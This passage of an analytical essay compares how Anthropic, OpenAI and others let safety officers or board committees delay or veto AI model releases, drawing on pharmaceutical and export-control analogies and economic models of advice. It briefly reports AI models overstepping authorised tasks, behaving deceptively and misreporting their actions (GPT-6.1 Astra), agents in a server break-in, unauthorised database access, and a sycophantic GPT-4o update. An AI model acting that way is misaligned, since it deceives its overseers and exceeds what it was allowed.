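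A dispute could also go to the board, which can normally overrule a chief executive. But the duty to inform the directors begins "following approval of a Risk Report", so if one of the two refuses to approve the report, nobody has to tell the board, though the officer could still call a director. Under version 2.2 the RSO had a personal duty to notify the board promptly of breaches that posed a material risk, but version 3.0 gives that duty to the company as a whole.

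Even without a rule for resolving disagreements, joint sign-off affects whether an override breaks company policy. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the SAG's advice and still follow the framework, but Anthropic's chief executive would break the policy, on its most natural reading, if he launched a model over the RSO's refusal. Employees could report him, anonymously if they liked. The board receives quarterly updates on such reports, and prompt notice of any that the company substantiates and considers a material safety risk. Roughly once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and it could easily find a missing approval.

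This protection also has gaps. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. A separate document that widened Anthropic's reporting channels in March 2026 may address this. The policy is also voluntary. Anthropic handles its legal duties in other documents, including one that Calvin described as a weaker framework with nothing binding on internal use. A launch without the RSO's approval might therefore break Anthropic's policy without breaking California's law.

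The officer's personal standing probably matters as much as the policy's wording. In October 2024 the post passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, chief science officer Jared Kaplan. Kaplan appears to still hold it, since thezvi's list of veto points names the CSO, and Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) described him in November as the chief scientist, with duties in evaluating models and reducing risk. Anthropic's policy doesn't state to whom the RSO reports, though a chief science officer would ordinarily report to the chief executive. The policy's only hint about reporting lines is a rule that staff must be able to send complaints to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO, which suggests that some executives do.

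A co-founder is much harder to dismiss than a compliance manager, and other employees would notice if he refused to sign. He also has a senior role in the research that produces the models, which is an odd position for the person checking whether they are safe to release.

How the RSO has used this power is not public. Anthropic has held models back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay of a model called Mythos among the costly choices the company has made for safety, according to thezvi. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But these are the chief executive's accounts of company decisions, and the announcement might have been the same if the RSO had refused to approve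 a launch and Amodei had then come to agree.

### Three offices with a legal power to refuse

Legislators have created several company posts whose holders can refuse to let something go ahead, two in medicine and one in the arms trade.

The European Union has required drug manufacturers to have a Qualified Person since 1975. Under its 2001 directive on medicines, which contains the current rules, a licensed manufacturer must always have at least one available. That person needs a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a similar subject, and usually at least two years of practical experience. Before a batch can go on sale, the Qualified Person "must certify in a register" that the company made and checked it according to the law and the terms of the product's approval.

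No manager of any rank can certify in the Qualified Person's place, though another Qualified Person at the company could. The company can also replace the Qualified Person, but must inform the regulator immediately if the replacement is unexpected. Surprisingly, a licence holder with the right qualifications may act as his own Qualified Person, which is a weakness. A Qualified Person's main risk is approving too much. EU countries may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as they open proceedings for failure to carry out the role's duties, and national law can add other penalties.

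American law gives the equivalent power to a department. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 211.22, each drug manufacturer must have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" drug products, ingredients, packaging and labels. The unit must also review the production records before the company releases a batch, and nobody else in the company may release what the unit has rejected. A drug released in breach of these rules is legally "adulterated", even if a laboratory would find nothing wrong with it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against both the drug and the person responsible, such as a manager who ignored the unit or someone in the unit who approved carelessly.

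Section 211.22 doesn't protect the quality unit's members from dismissal or specify who appoints them, so it is no better than Anthropic's policy on this point. The unit's authority comes largely from the FDA's inspectors, who can check the batch records to see whether the unit approved each release. Managers could fire a stubborn head of quality, but they would still need a quality unit's approval and would have to explain the records.

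The arms-export rule deals most directly with reprisals. An American company that wants to export military equipment generally needs a licence from the State Department, and an "empowered official" at the company must sign the application. The official must work directly for the company, or for a subsidiary, in a position with authority over policy or management. The regulation (22 CFR 120.67) gives the official independent authority to look into any aspect of a proposed export, to check that it is legal, and to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse".

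A company can have more than one empowered official, so a manager who meets a refusal may try another. Signing too easily is risky for the second official, because willful violations of the export law, including false statements in an application, can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. Even if that official signs, the government still reviews the application and can reject it.

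These offices show that an employee can hold a real power to refuse, which answers a common doubt about the RSO. The empowered official, for example, has to be an employee. But nobody outside the company stops a launch, or punishes it, when the RSO's signature is missing. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's annual procedural review, which the company commissions itself.

These officers also have an easier question to answer. A Qualified Person checks a batch against specifications approved by regulators, who have already weighed the medicine's benefits against its side effects. An empowered official checks whether an export is legal and whether the application is accurate. Neither has to decide how much danger the world should accept in exchange for a useful product. The RSO was closer to this position under version 2.2, which had thresholds and required safeguards to check against. Under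 version 3.0, the RSO and the chief executive have to weigh the risks and benefits themselves, which makes the RSO's refusal easier to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

### The case for a blocking officer

The main advantage of a required signature is that the launch waits until somebody has agreed to it. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, the officer would have to review and accept the finding that testers got past the filter in 9 of 60 attempts before the model could be released. The officer doesn't need the courage to object, because the launch waits while they are unconvinced or still reading.

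An executive can hear advice and ignore it, but one who needs the officer's agreement has to ask what would be enough to get it, and then provide it. The answer might be engineers to finish the repair sooner, or a release to vetted customers only. Version 2.2 had a procedure for this kind of bargain. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the RSO could approve faster substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or switching to a less capable model for risky subjects. Product teams that expect such a negotiation also have a reason to show the officer their test results early, when changes are easier to make.

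A formal power to refuse makes refusal less personal. An adviser whose warning is ignored must either give up or go over her boss's head, which most people dislike doing to someone who decides their pay. An officer with signing power can decline to sign and still be doing the job. The American export rule treats refusing to sign as one of the official's ordinary functions, like checking the paperwork. Over time, this should make it easier for an officer to refuse small things, and so make a refusal on a large matter less of a shock.

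Joint sign-off can also help the chief executive. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026, as thezvi noted, and a listed company's chief executive will face investors who want releases on time. He can tell them that the policy requires a second signature and that he doesn't have it. This only works if people believe he can't replace the officer to get the signature, so a chief executive who takes safety seriously has a reason to want the missing rules on appointment and removal too.

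Anthropic doesn't publish what the RSO asked for or turned down, so outsiders don't know how often any of this happens there. The argument is based on how people usually behave when they need someone's consent.

### Deadlock, error and over-caution

Joint sign-off can stall a launch if the two officers disagree. Delay may be the safe outcome when the new model is the more dangerous one. But if the new model would replace one whose filter lets more harmful content through, each week of delay keeps the worse product in use. Delay may also hold back a defence that other companies need, such as a tool for finding software flaws before attackers do.

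An appeal could fix most of this. A company could let either person take a dispute to the outside directors after, say, ten days, with the model unreleased until they decide. The executive who wants the launch couldn't override the refusal alone. The officer would lose the power to block a release indefinitely, but few people would want one employee to have that power. Both people should have to agree to a release, but either should be able to withdraw a model that is causing harm. Anthropic sets out neither rule, but could add both in a few sentences.

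The next objection is that one person can be wrong. Requiring a second signature lets fewer dangerous models out but holds back more harmless ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company considers 100 launches, 10 of them dangerous. The chief executive, judging alone, approves a dangerous launch 30% of the time and wrongly holds a harmless one 10% of the time, so 3 dangerous models get out and 9 harmless ones are held back. If each launch also needs approval from an officer who is equally fallible but errs independently, both have to err for a dangerous model to get out. That happens 9% of the time, so about 1 does. But either can wrongly stop a harmless launch, so about 17 are held back.

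Whether avoiding 2 dangerous launches is worth 8 extra delays depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the risks these policies cover, it seems worth it. A company can usually correct a mistaken hold within weeks by retesting the model or changing the safeguards, but nobody can undo the release of instructions for a biological weapon. For milder risks, requiring a second signature could easily do more harm than good.

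The calculations depend on the officer and the chief executive making different mistakes. Anthropic's design is weakest here, because both read the same Risk Report, written by the same staff. If the tests in it understate what the model can do, both will be too confident, and the second signature adds nothing. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

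Outside reviewers could catch such errors. In October 2026, according to thezvi, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. But under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the LTBT do and has 30 days to comment, so the two signatures usually come first. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing outside review before the board and the trustees receive the report. Finishing it before the officer signs would better inform the decision to sign.

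Product teams are most likely to complain that the officer is too cautious. Everyone will know who signed off on a model that does harm, but hardly anyone will find out that a blocked model would have been harmless, because the proof would have been its safe release. An officer with something to lose personally has even more reason to refuse.

A clear standard limits this. Under EU guidance, a Qualified Person can still certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process if the product meets its registered specifications. A company could similarly require the RSO to put a refusal in writing and state what evidence would change the decision. Engineers can work towards a condition such as "the filter must hold in 59 of 60 attempts", and directors can question it. Anthropic's policy requires an explanation in the Risk Report when the company goes ahead, but not when the RSO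 refuses.

At Anthropic, though, an officer seems less likely to be too cautious than too permissive. The last two people named to the post were co-founders with senior technical jobs, who presumably own a good deal of the company and want its models to succeed. Anthropic has also adopted the view that pausing while others continue can make the world less safe, which gives an officer a respectable reason to sign even when the risk is high in absolute terms. If that reason plays a major role in the decision, the board and the LTBT must also approve, but this check depends on someone disclosing that it did.

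## Board committees that can delay or reverse a release

A company can also let its managers decide on releases but give the board of directors, which the chief executive already answers to, the power to stop them. Anthropic does this in one case, when a Risk Report relies heavily on what competitors are doing and so needs approval from the board and the LTBT. OpenAI goes further. Its SAG can only advise, but a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can hold a model back, and the company has included that power in written commitments to two state governments.

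### How the directors got this power

OpenAI's directors have had some power over releases since December 2023, and the company has changed the arrangement three times.

| Date | Who holds the power | Where the chief executive sits | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The full board | Not on the board | Reverse management's decision or order a different course |
| May 2024 | The SSC | On the committee | Recommend a course to the full board |
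| September 2024 | The SSC, together with the full board | On the full board only | Delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns |
| October 2025 | The SSC, as a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company | On the full board only | Require safeguards or halt a release, plus an "effective approval right" |

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework let the board reverse decisions by the company's leadership, and version 2 kept that power. OpenAI published the original in December 2023, a month after its previous board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, so until then the directors could have reversed his decisions without his vote.

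Two months later, OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members included four directors, one of them Altman. Five senior technical staff also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. It had the expertise to understand a test report, but its members included Altman, whose decisions it would be checking, and several people who worked for him.

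The review led to a different committee, which no longer included Altman or the technical staff. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

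The new committee had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". OpenAI set no time limit, so if the committee also decides when its concerns have been addressed, it can delay a model indefinitely, much like a veto. But OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which included Altman, and didn't make clear whether the committee's four members could delay a launch by themselves.

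### The terms with Delaware and California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it wanted to turn the business that the nonprofit controlled into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, partly to make it easier to raise money. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, in exchange for a list of commitments.

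The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describe the main power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in nearly the same words. The committee can require safeguards and can go as far as stopping a launch altogether, even if the model's risk falls within the limits that the company's own rules allow. The directors therefore don't have to show that the company broke its own framework. If they think the tests were poor, or see a harm that the framework doesn't cover, they can stop a model that passed every test. In an Associated Press interview published by The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said that his committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" as well as threats to humanity.

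California also obtained a promise that the nonprofit and the new company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Like joint sign-off, this right would make a launch wait until the directors agree, but the memorandum doesn't make clear whether every launch needs approval. It describes the right as consistent with existing practice, which suggests that the contract added little, and Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI hasn't published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant wording and explain which decisions count as "safety and security".

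The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and "will not be a member of the PBC Board" (the PBC is the new company). Both documents name Kolter as the first chair. They don't restrict the other seats, and when the agreements came out, the other three members also sat on the company's board. However, the company's charter requires directors who deal with safety and security to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

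The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. Almost the same people sit on both boards, so they would mostly be removing themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, made this point in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, though he counted the committee's power to halt releases as a "silver lining". OpenAI promised that by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain, it hadn't named one as of early September, and the two directors it had added over the summer sat on both boards.

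OpenAI can't drop these terms as easily as it can rewrite its safety framework. The memorandum with California ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The nonprofit must also warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission, which suggests that both sides expected changes. California could still argue in court that a much weaker committee would break OpenAI's promise. Neither document covers whether the foundation's full board, which includes Altman, can overrule the committee.

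### Delay before a launch, reversal after it

Most boards would want much stronger evidence to reverse a release than to delay one for two more weeks of testing. During a delay, customers keep using the older model and the company loses some weeks of sales. A reversal takes away a model that customers already use and may have built products on, and the directors have to admit in public that the company made a mistake.

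How much a reversal achieves depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a company plans to offer a model for 200 days and the board withdraws it after 20. If the harm builds up evenly, as it might with a chatbot that encourages vulnerable users' delusions, the withdrawal prevents 90% of it. OpenAI's managers made a similar withdrawal in April 2025, removing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users too much. But if an attacker needs the model for only one afternoon to find a way into a power company's network, withdrawing it on day 20 may prevent nothing.

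A release is hardest to reverse once the model's weights are public. OpenAI's executives acknowledged this in July 2025, when they postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated."

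The right to reverse a release lets directors use evidence from real customers. Some problems appear only when millions of people use a model in ways the testers didn't think of. A board therefore has good reason to want the power both to delay and to reverse a release, and to rely on delay for harms that nobody can undo.

### What the committee sees, and when

The directors can delay a launch only if they hear about a problem in time. Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on test results and on monitoring after release, and its members meet representatives of the safety and security teams. Much of what the directors know about a launch therefore comes from people who want it to go ahead. OpenAI didn't specify how long before a launch its leadership must brief the committee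 or who decides that a release is major.

The 2025 agreements let the chair, Kolter, attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receive whatever its directors receive, including any extra material on safety. This improves his access to information, but it doesn't help if management hasn't informed the directors either.

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was assuming that Molo could prove the facts, so his testimony isn't evidence that this happened. But a board could easily miss a launch this way, since directors who believe that a model needs no review have little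 reason to ask for one.

The Hugging Face break-in raises a similar question about tests before release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack. The SSC's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have asked the company to stop. It isn't public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

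### Whether it has stopped a release

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever held back a model, because its proceedings were confidential.

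Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's power has affected launches. The informal delays are perhaps more interesting than the two formal ones because they suggest that launches wait for the committee's final review. If so, the directors can hold a model by asking a question, as they could with a formal approval right. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and in the quoted testimony he didn't say which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect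 the committee, or that it asks only for what they were already willing to give.

OpenAI's better-known delays are not clear evidence that its board committee has used its power over releases. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the August slowdown as the company following its Preparedness Framework, and neither that article nor CBS News' report on GPT-6.1 Astra mentions the committee. No public record shows the committee cancelling a release outright.

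### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the executives were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

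The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company is to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
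3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. designate an independent board committee to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

None of the committee's duties under the accord includes a power to delay or block a release. The duty to ensure that problems get fixed comes closest. A determined committee might read it as a reason to hold a model until the problem is fixed, but the company could just as well release the model and fix it afterwards. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can largely decide how demanding its own audit will be.

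OpenAI's SSC already has more power than the accord calls for. But the accord gives directors better access to information than the terms OpenAI has published for the SSC, because directors are supposed to hear from the internal checkers and the outside auditor as well as from management. A company that combined the two would have a committee that could stop a launch and had sources other than management to help it decide when to do so.

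### The case for using directors

Directors already outrank chief executives because they hire them and can dismiss them. Anthropic's RSO has to rely on a company policy that doesn't specify what happens when the chief executive disagrees, whereas a director who disagrees has a legal right to call for a vote. Directors also don't work alongside the product team whose launch they might delay, and they don't depend on the chief executive for promotion.

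This arrangement also lets managers keep making ordinary decisions quickly. Most releases carry little risk of severe harm, and a chief executive who knows the product can approve them without a second signature, while the board intervenes in the few that worry it.

OpenAI's committee also has the backing of the two attorneys general. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to KPBS (2025).

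### Part-time directors and borrowed information

The most obvious objection to these committees is that their members have other jobs. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Astra, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6 Cyber within about ten weeks. Four people who meet between other commitments can't study the evidence on each model the way its engineers can. They will tend to see a summary, and whoever writes it can influence the decision.

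Directors of listed companies have the same problem with financial accounts, which few of them could check personally. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses this by making the board's audit committee responsible for hiring and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them. Part-time directors therefore get some of their information from people who work for them.

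OpenAI's agreement with California would allow something similar. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable free access to its models, research and employees, and if they disagree about how much the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could ask through that board for a dozen engineers and enough computing time to rerun the tests that worry it. The nonprofit doesn't seem to have used the clause this way. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September 2026, that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

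The committee lacks technical staff partly because it was made more independent. In May 2024 its members included five of OpenAI's leading specialists, but they reported to the chief executive, and the September version dropped them. Kolter knows machine learning very well, but he can't cover biology, computer security and mental health alone, though Nakasone can help with security. Reinstating the specialists as members would bring back the conflict of interest, but the committee could hire a few people who answer only to it. It could also ask the outside groups that OpenAI has agreed to embed in the company to send their findings on each major model to the committee and management at the same time.

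## When a power to block changes the decision, and when advice is enough

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, while the company's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend against one. The power to halt a release matters only when an executive would otherwise have approved it against advice, and nobody outside the company knows how often that happens. Economists have modelled for decades when a decision-maker listens to an adviser who knows more but has slightly different goals, and their results give some idea of when a veto would change a launch.

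### Why an interested expert gives blunt advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something a decision-maker doesn't. The expert sends a message that the decision-maker can't check, and she then chooses an action that affects them both. The message affects them only through that action. If the two want different things, the expert never reports exactly what he knows. He reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and he can distinguish fewer ranges as their interests move apart.

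An invented example shows why. Suppose a model needs somewhere between 0 and 100 days of extra testing, every number is equally likely, and only the safety body knows the right one. The executive wants the right number, but the body always wants 10 days more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the number it wants. If the body named an exact number, it would be tempted to add 10. The executive would expect this and subtract 10, so the body would add 20, and the body's numbers would soon tell the executive nothing about how much testing the model needs.

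The body can still say honestly whether the model needs more or less than 30 days, and the executive will then choose the middle of that range, 15 days or 65. If the true figure is exactly 30, the body would like 40 days, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. A body that wanted only 5 extra days could honestly report which of three ranges the figure falls in, but one that wanted 25 or more could convey nothing.

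This is close to a worst case. An AI company's executives can read the test results themselves, and they will deal with the same safety staff at the next launch, so habitual exaggeration would backfire. Still, the model explains how an honest and competent safety team can end up with little influence. The executive only has to suspect that the team would ask for more time whatever it found.

### Handing over the decision

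An executive who gets such vague advice may do better to let the expert decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds as long as their disagreement is small compared with the executive's uncertainty. In the testing example, a safety body in full control would always choose 10 days too many. An executive acting on its advice would typically miss by about 18 days, and one with no advice by about 29. By giving up control, she accepts a small, steady error to avoid the larger errors that vague advice causes.

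Dessein also found that a boss who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who expects a refusal proposes whatever will get approval, and the boss learns less. The result doesn't apply well to a safety officer's veto, because the veto holder in Dessein's model knows less than the expert, while a safety officer usually knows more about a model's risks than the chief executive does. It applies better to a board that can reverse its managers, since managers who fear a reversal have a reason to describe a launch in whatever way will win the directors' approval.

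Other economists have found more use for vetoes. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) describes a model by Marino in which a veto can work better than full delegation, even when the boss and the expert disagree only slightly, because it discourages the expert from proposing certain poor projects. It also cites Mylovanov, who showed that a boss can get the best available outcome from a veto if she chooses carefully what happens after a refusal. For an AI company, that could mean deciding in advance whether a refused model stays in the laboratory or goes to vetted customers.

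Garfagnini and colleagues' model fits a launch better than Dessein's, because the only choices are to accept a project or reject it. Their adviser has evidence about the project's quality and is biased towards accepting it. If the boss has no evidence of her own and the bias is small, taking advice and handing over the decision lead to the same choices. A boss who would reject the project without advice ignores the adviser once the bias passes a certain size, and she is then better off keeping the decision.

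The effect of advice also depends on what the executive would do without it. An adviser who leans towards accepting is easy to believe when he recommends rejection. A safety body presumably leans towards rejection, so an executive will readily believe it when it clears a model and may discount its objections. The body's influence therefore depends mostly on its approvals being believed if the company holds every model until someone convinces it to launch, whereas if the company launches unless someone objects, its objections have to be believed, which is harder to achieve.

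### When the executive ignores a warning

A second invented example shows how much the two sides' preferences can differ before advice stops working. A model's risk, *r*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the safety body sees it. A launch is worth 0.8 − *r* to the executive and 0.4 − *r* to the body, and holding the model is worth 0 to both. So the executive would launch if she knew the risk was below 0.8, but the body wants a launch only if the risk is below 0.4.

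The body says "stop" whenever the risk is above 0.4. The executive then knows only that the risk is between 0.4 and 1, which makes it 0.7 on average. A launch is still worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 to her, so she launches. She also launches when the body says "go", so its advice has no effect.

An executive with a threshold of 0.6 would comply with a "stop", because launching anyway would be worth −0.1 to her. In general, an executive will follow the advice if her threshold is below the average risk when the safety body says "stop", which is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. If her threshold is higher, only a veto changes the outcome.

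The body could also persuade the more eager executive by objecting less often. If it said "stop" only when the risk exceeded a threshold just above 0.6, the average risk behind a "stop" would be just over 0.8, and even she would hold the model. The body would have to accept launches with risks between 0.4 and 0.6, which it dislikes. But each model would still be worth 0.06 to it on average, close to the 0.08 it would get with a veto and far above the −0.10 it would get if the executive ignored it.

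The body would find it hard to keep to that restraint. If the risk were 0.5, it would want to say "stop" and have the executive believe the risk was above 0.6. Once she suspects this, she goes back to ignoring its advice. Garfagnini and colleagues found the same problem in their model, where an adviser with too strong a lean would gain if he could bind himself to a weaker one. A safety body could do so by publishing which test result would trigger an objection, so that executives could see whether it was applying its own standard.

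A veto doesn't always benefit the public. Suppose a launch is worth *p* − *r* to the public, where *r* is the model's risk and *p* is the risk at which the public breaks even. If the executive launches everything, the average risk is 0.5, so the average value per model is *p* − 0.5. With a veto, only 40% of the models are launched, with an average risk of 0.2, so the average value per model, counting blocked models as zero, is 0.4 × (*p* − 0.2). The veto is better for the public only if *p* is below 0.7, because above that the body blocks too many models whose benefits outweigh their risks. For the severe harms that safety frameworks cover, *p* is probably well below the executive's threshold, since outsiders bear most of the damage and the company gets the revenue.

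### When both sides can see the risk

So far we have assumed that only the safety body knows the risk. But a chief executive can also read the reports, ask the red team questions and try the model herself. If she sees *r* as clearly as the body does, she will hold back any model with *r* above 0.8 without being told, and both sides will agree to launch any model with *r* below 0.4. They then disagree only when *r* is between 0.4 and 0.8.

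| Executive | Models launched if the body only advises | Models launched if the body has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.6, can't see the risk | 40% | 40% |
| Threshold 0.8, can't see the risk | 100% | 40% |
| Threshold 0.8, sees the risk | 80% | 40% |

Advice won't change the decisions of an executive who already knows everything the safety body could tell her but disagrees with it about how much risk is worth taking. A veto still stops the disputed 40% of models, which have an average risk of 0.6, so it now helps the public only if the public's risk threshold is below 0.6. The case for a veto is a little weaker here because the executive already holds back the most dangerous models herself.

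Real executives fall between these extremes. They know some of the risk and partly disagree with their safety staff, and the right remedy depends on whether missing information or disagreement is the larger problem. If a chief executive would stop the launch once she understood the red team's findings, the company needs clear reports and a rule requiring her to read them. A veto helps when she understands the findings and wants to launch anyway.

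### What a second signature does to the first

When a release needs joint sign-off, each signatory can approve it on weaker evidence than she would accept if she were deciding alone. Garfagnini and colleagues compared advice with a rule under which a project goes ahead only if two people, each with some evidence of their own, both vote for it. Under this rule, each voter reasons that her vote matters only if the other person votes yes, and that the other person's yes is itself evidence that the project is good.

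Their equations allow a rough calculation. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each person sees an evidence score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for safe models. Someone deciding alone would approve any score above one half, releasing 25% of the dangerous models and holding back 25% of the safe ones. If two people must both approve, each would accept any score above one third, and together they would release about 20% of the dangerous models and hold back about 21% of the safe ones.

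If they had both kept the bar at one half, they would have released only 6% of the dangerous models, but they would also have held back 44% of the safe ones. Lowering the bar is sensible when the two mistakes are equally bad. But a board that added a second signature to get the release rate for dangerous models down to 6% would miss that target. The earlier estimate that a second signature cuts dangerous launches from 3 to about 1 is probably too optimistic, because it assumed that neither signatory would lower the bar.

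In Garfagnini and colleagues' model, a decision-maker with her own evidence does better to hear the recommendation of an adviser who leans towards approval, and then decide, than to require both their votes. The result fits a board listening to a chief executive who wants to launch, but not a chief executive listening to a cautious safety officer. It also assumes that the two don't talk before voting, and that the decision-maker's evidence is as good as the adviser's, which is far from true of OpenAI's part-time directors.

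### The model that OpenAI shelved

Based on the models, one would look for cases where a safety body and an executive disagreed, then check who prevailed. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the most prominent candidates, but they are poor evidence.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model overstepped its authorised tasks, showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off".

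Jain's remark suggests that someone weighed the test results against other aims, but it doesn't show who recommended the decision or who made it. OpenAI wrote in November that staff "may" review such determinations with the SAG, under the SSC's oversight, so it is unclear whether the SAG reviewed this one. The recommendation could equally have come from Jain's own staff. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the leaders who assess cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to Jain. OpenAI described this structure while denying a Financial Times report that it had dissolved its Preparedness team.

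Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that no private company should make it. If OpenAI can decide by itself to hold a model, it can also decide by itself to release the next one, and the public does not learn in either case whether the advisers agreed.

The timing also makes the decision hard to interpret. By late September the Hugging Face break-in was well known, an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace. An executive in that position has a lower threshold than usual, because another incident would hurt the company far more than a delayed product. In the numerical example, this pressure could lower her threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, so that she follows advice in September that she would have ignored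 in March. Showing that OpenAI's executives normally follow such advice would require a case from a quieter month.

### The training pauses

OpenAI also slowed or stopped training several times. In August, early tests couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so the company paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. On 18 August Altman announced a further pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. ETV Bharat reported that he wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities ran ahead of its safety work.

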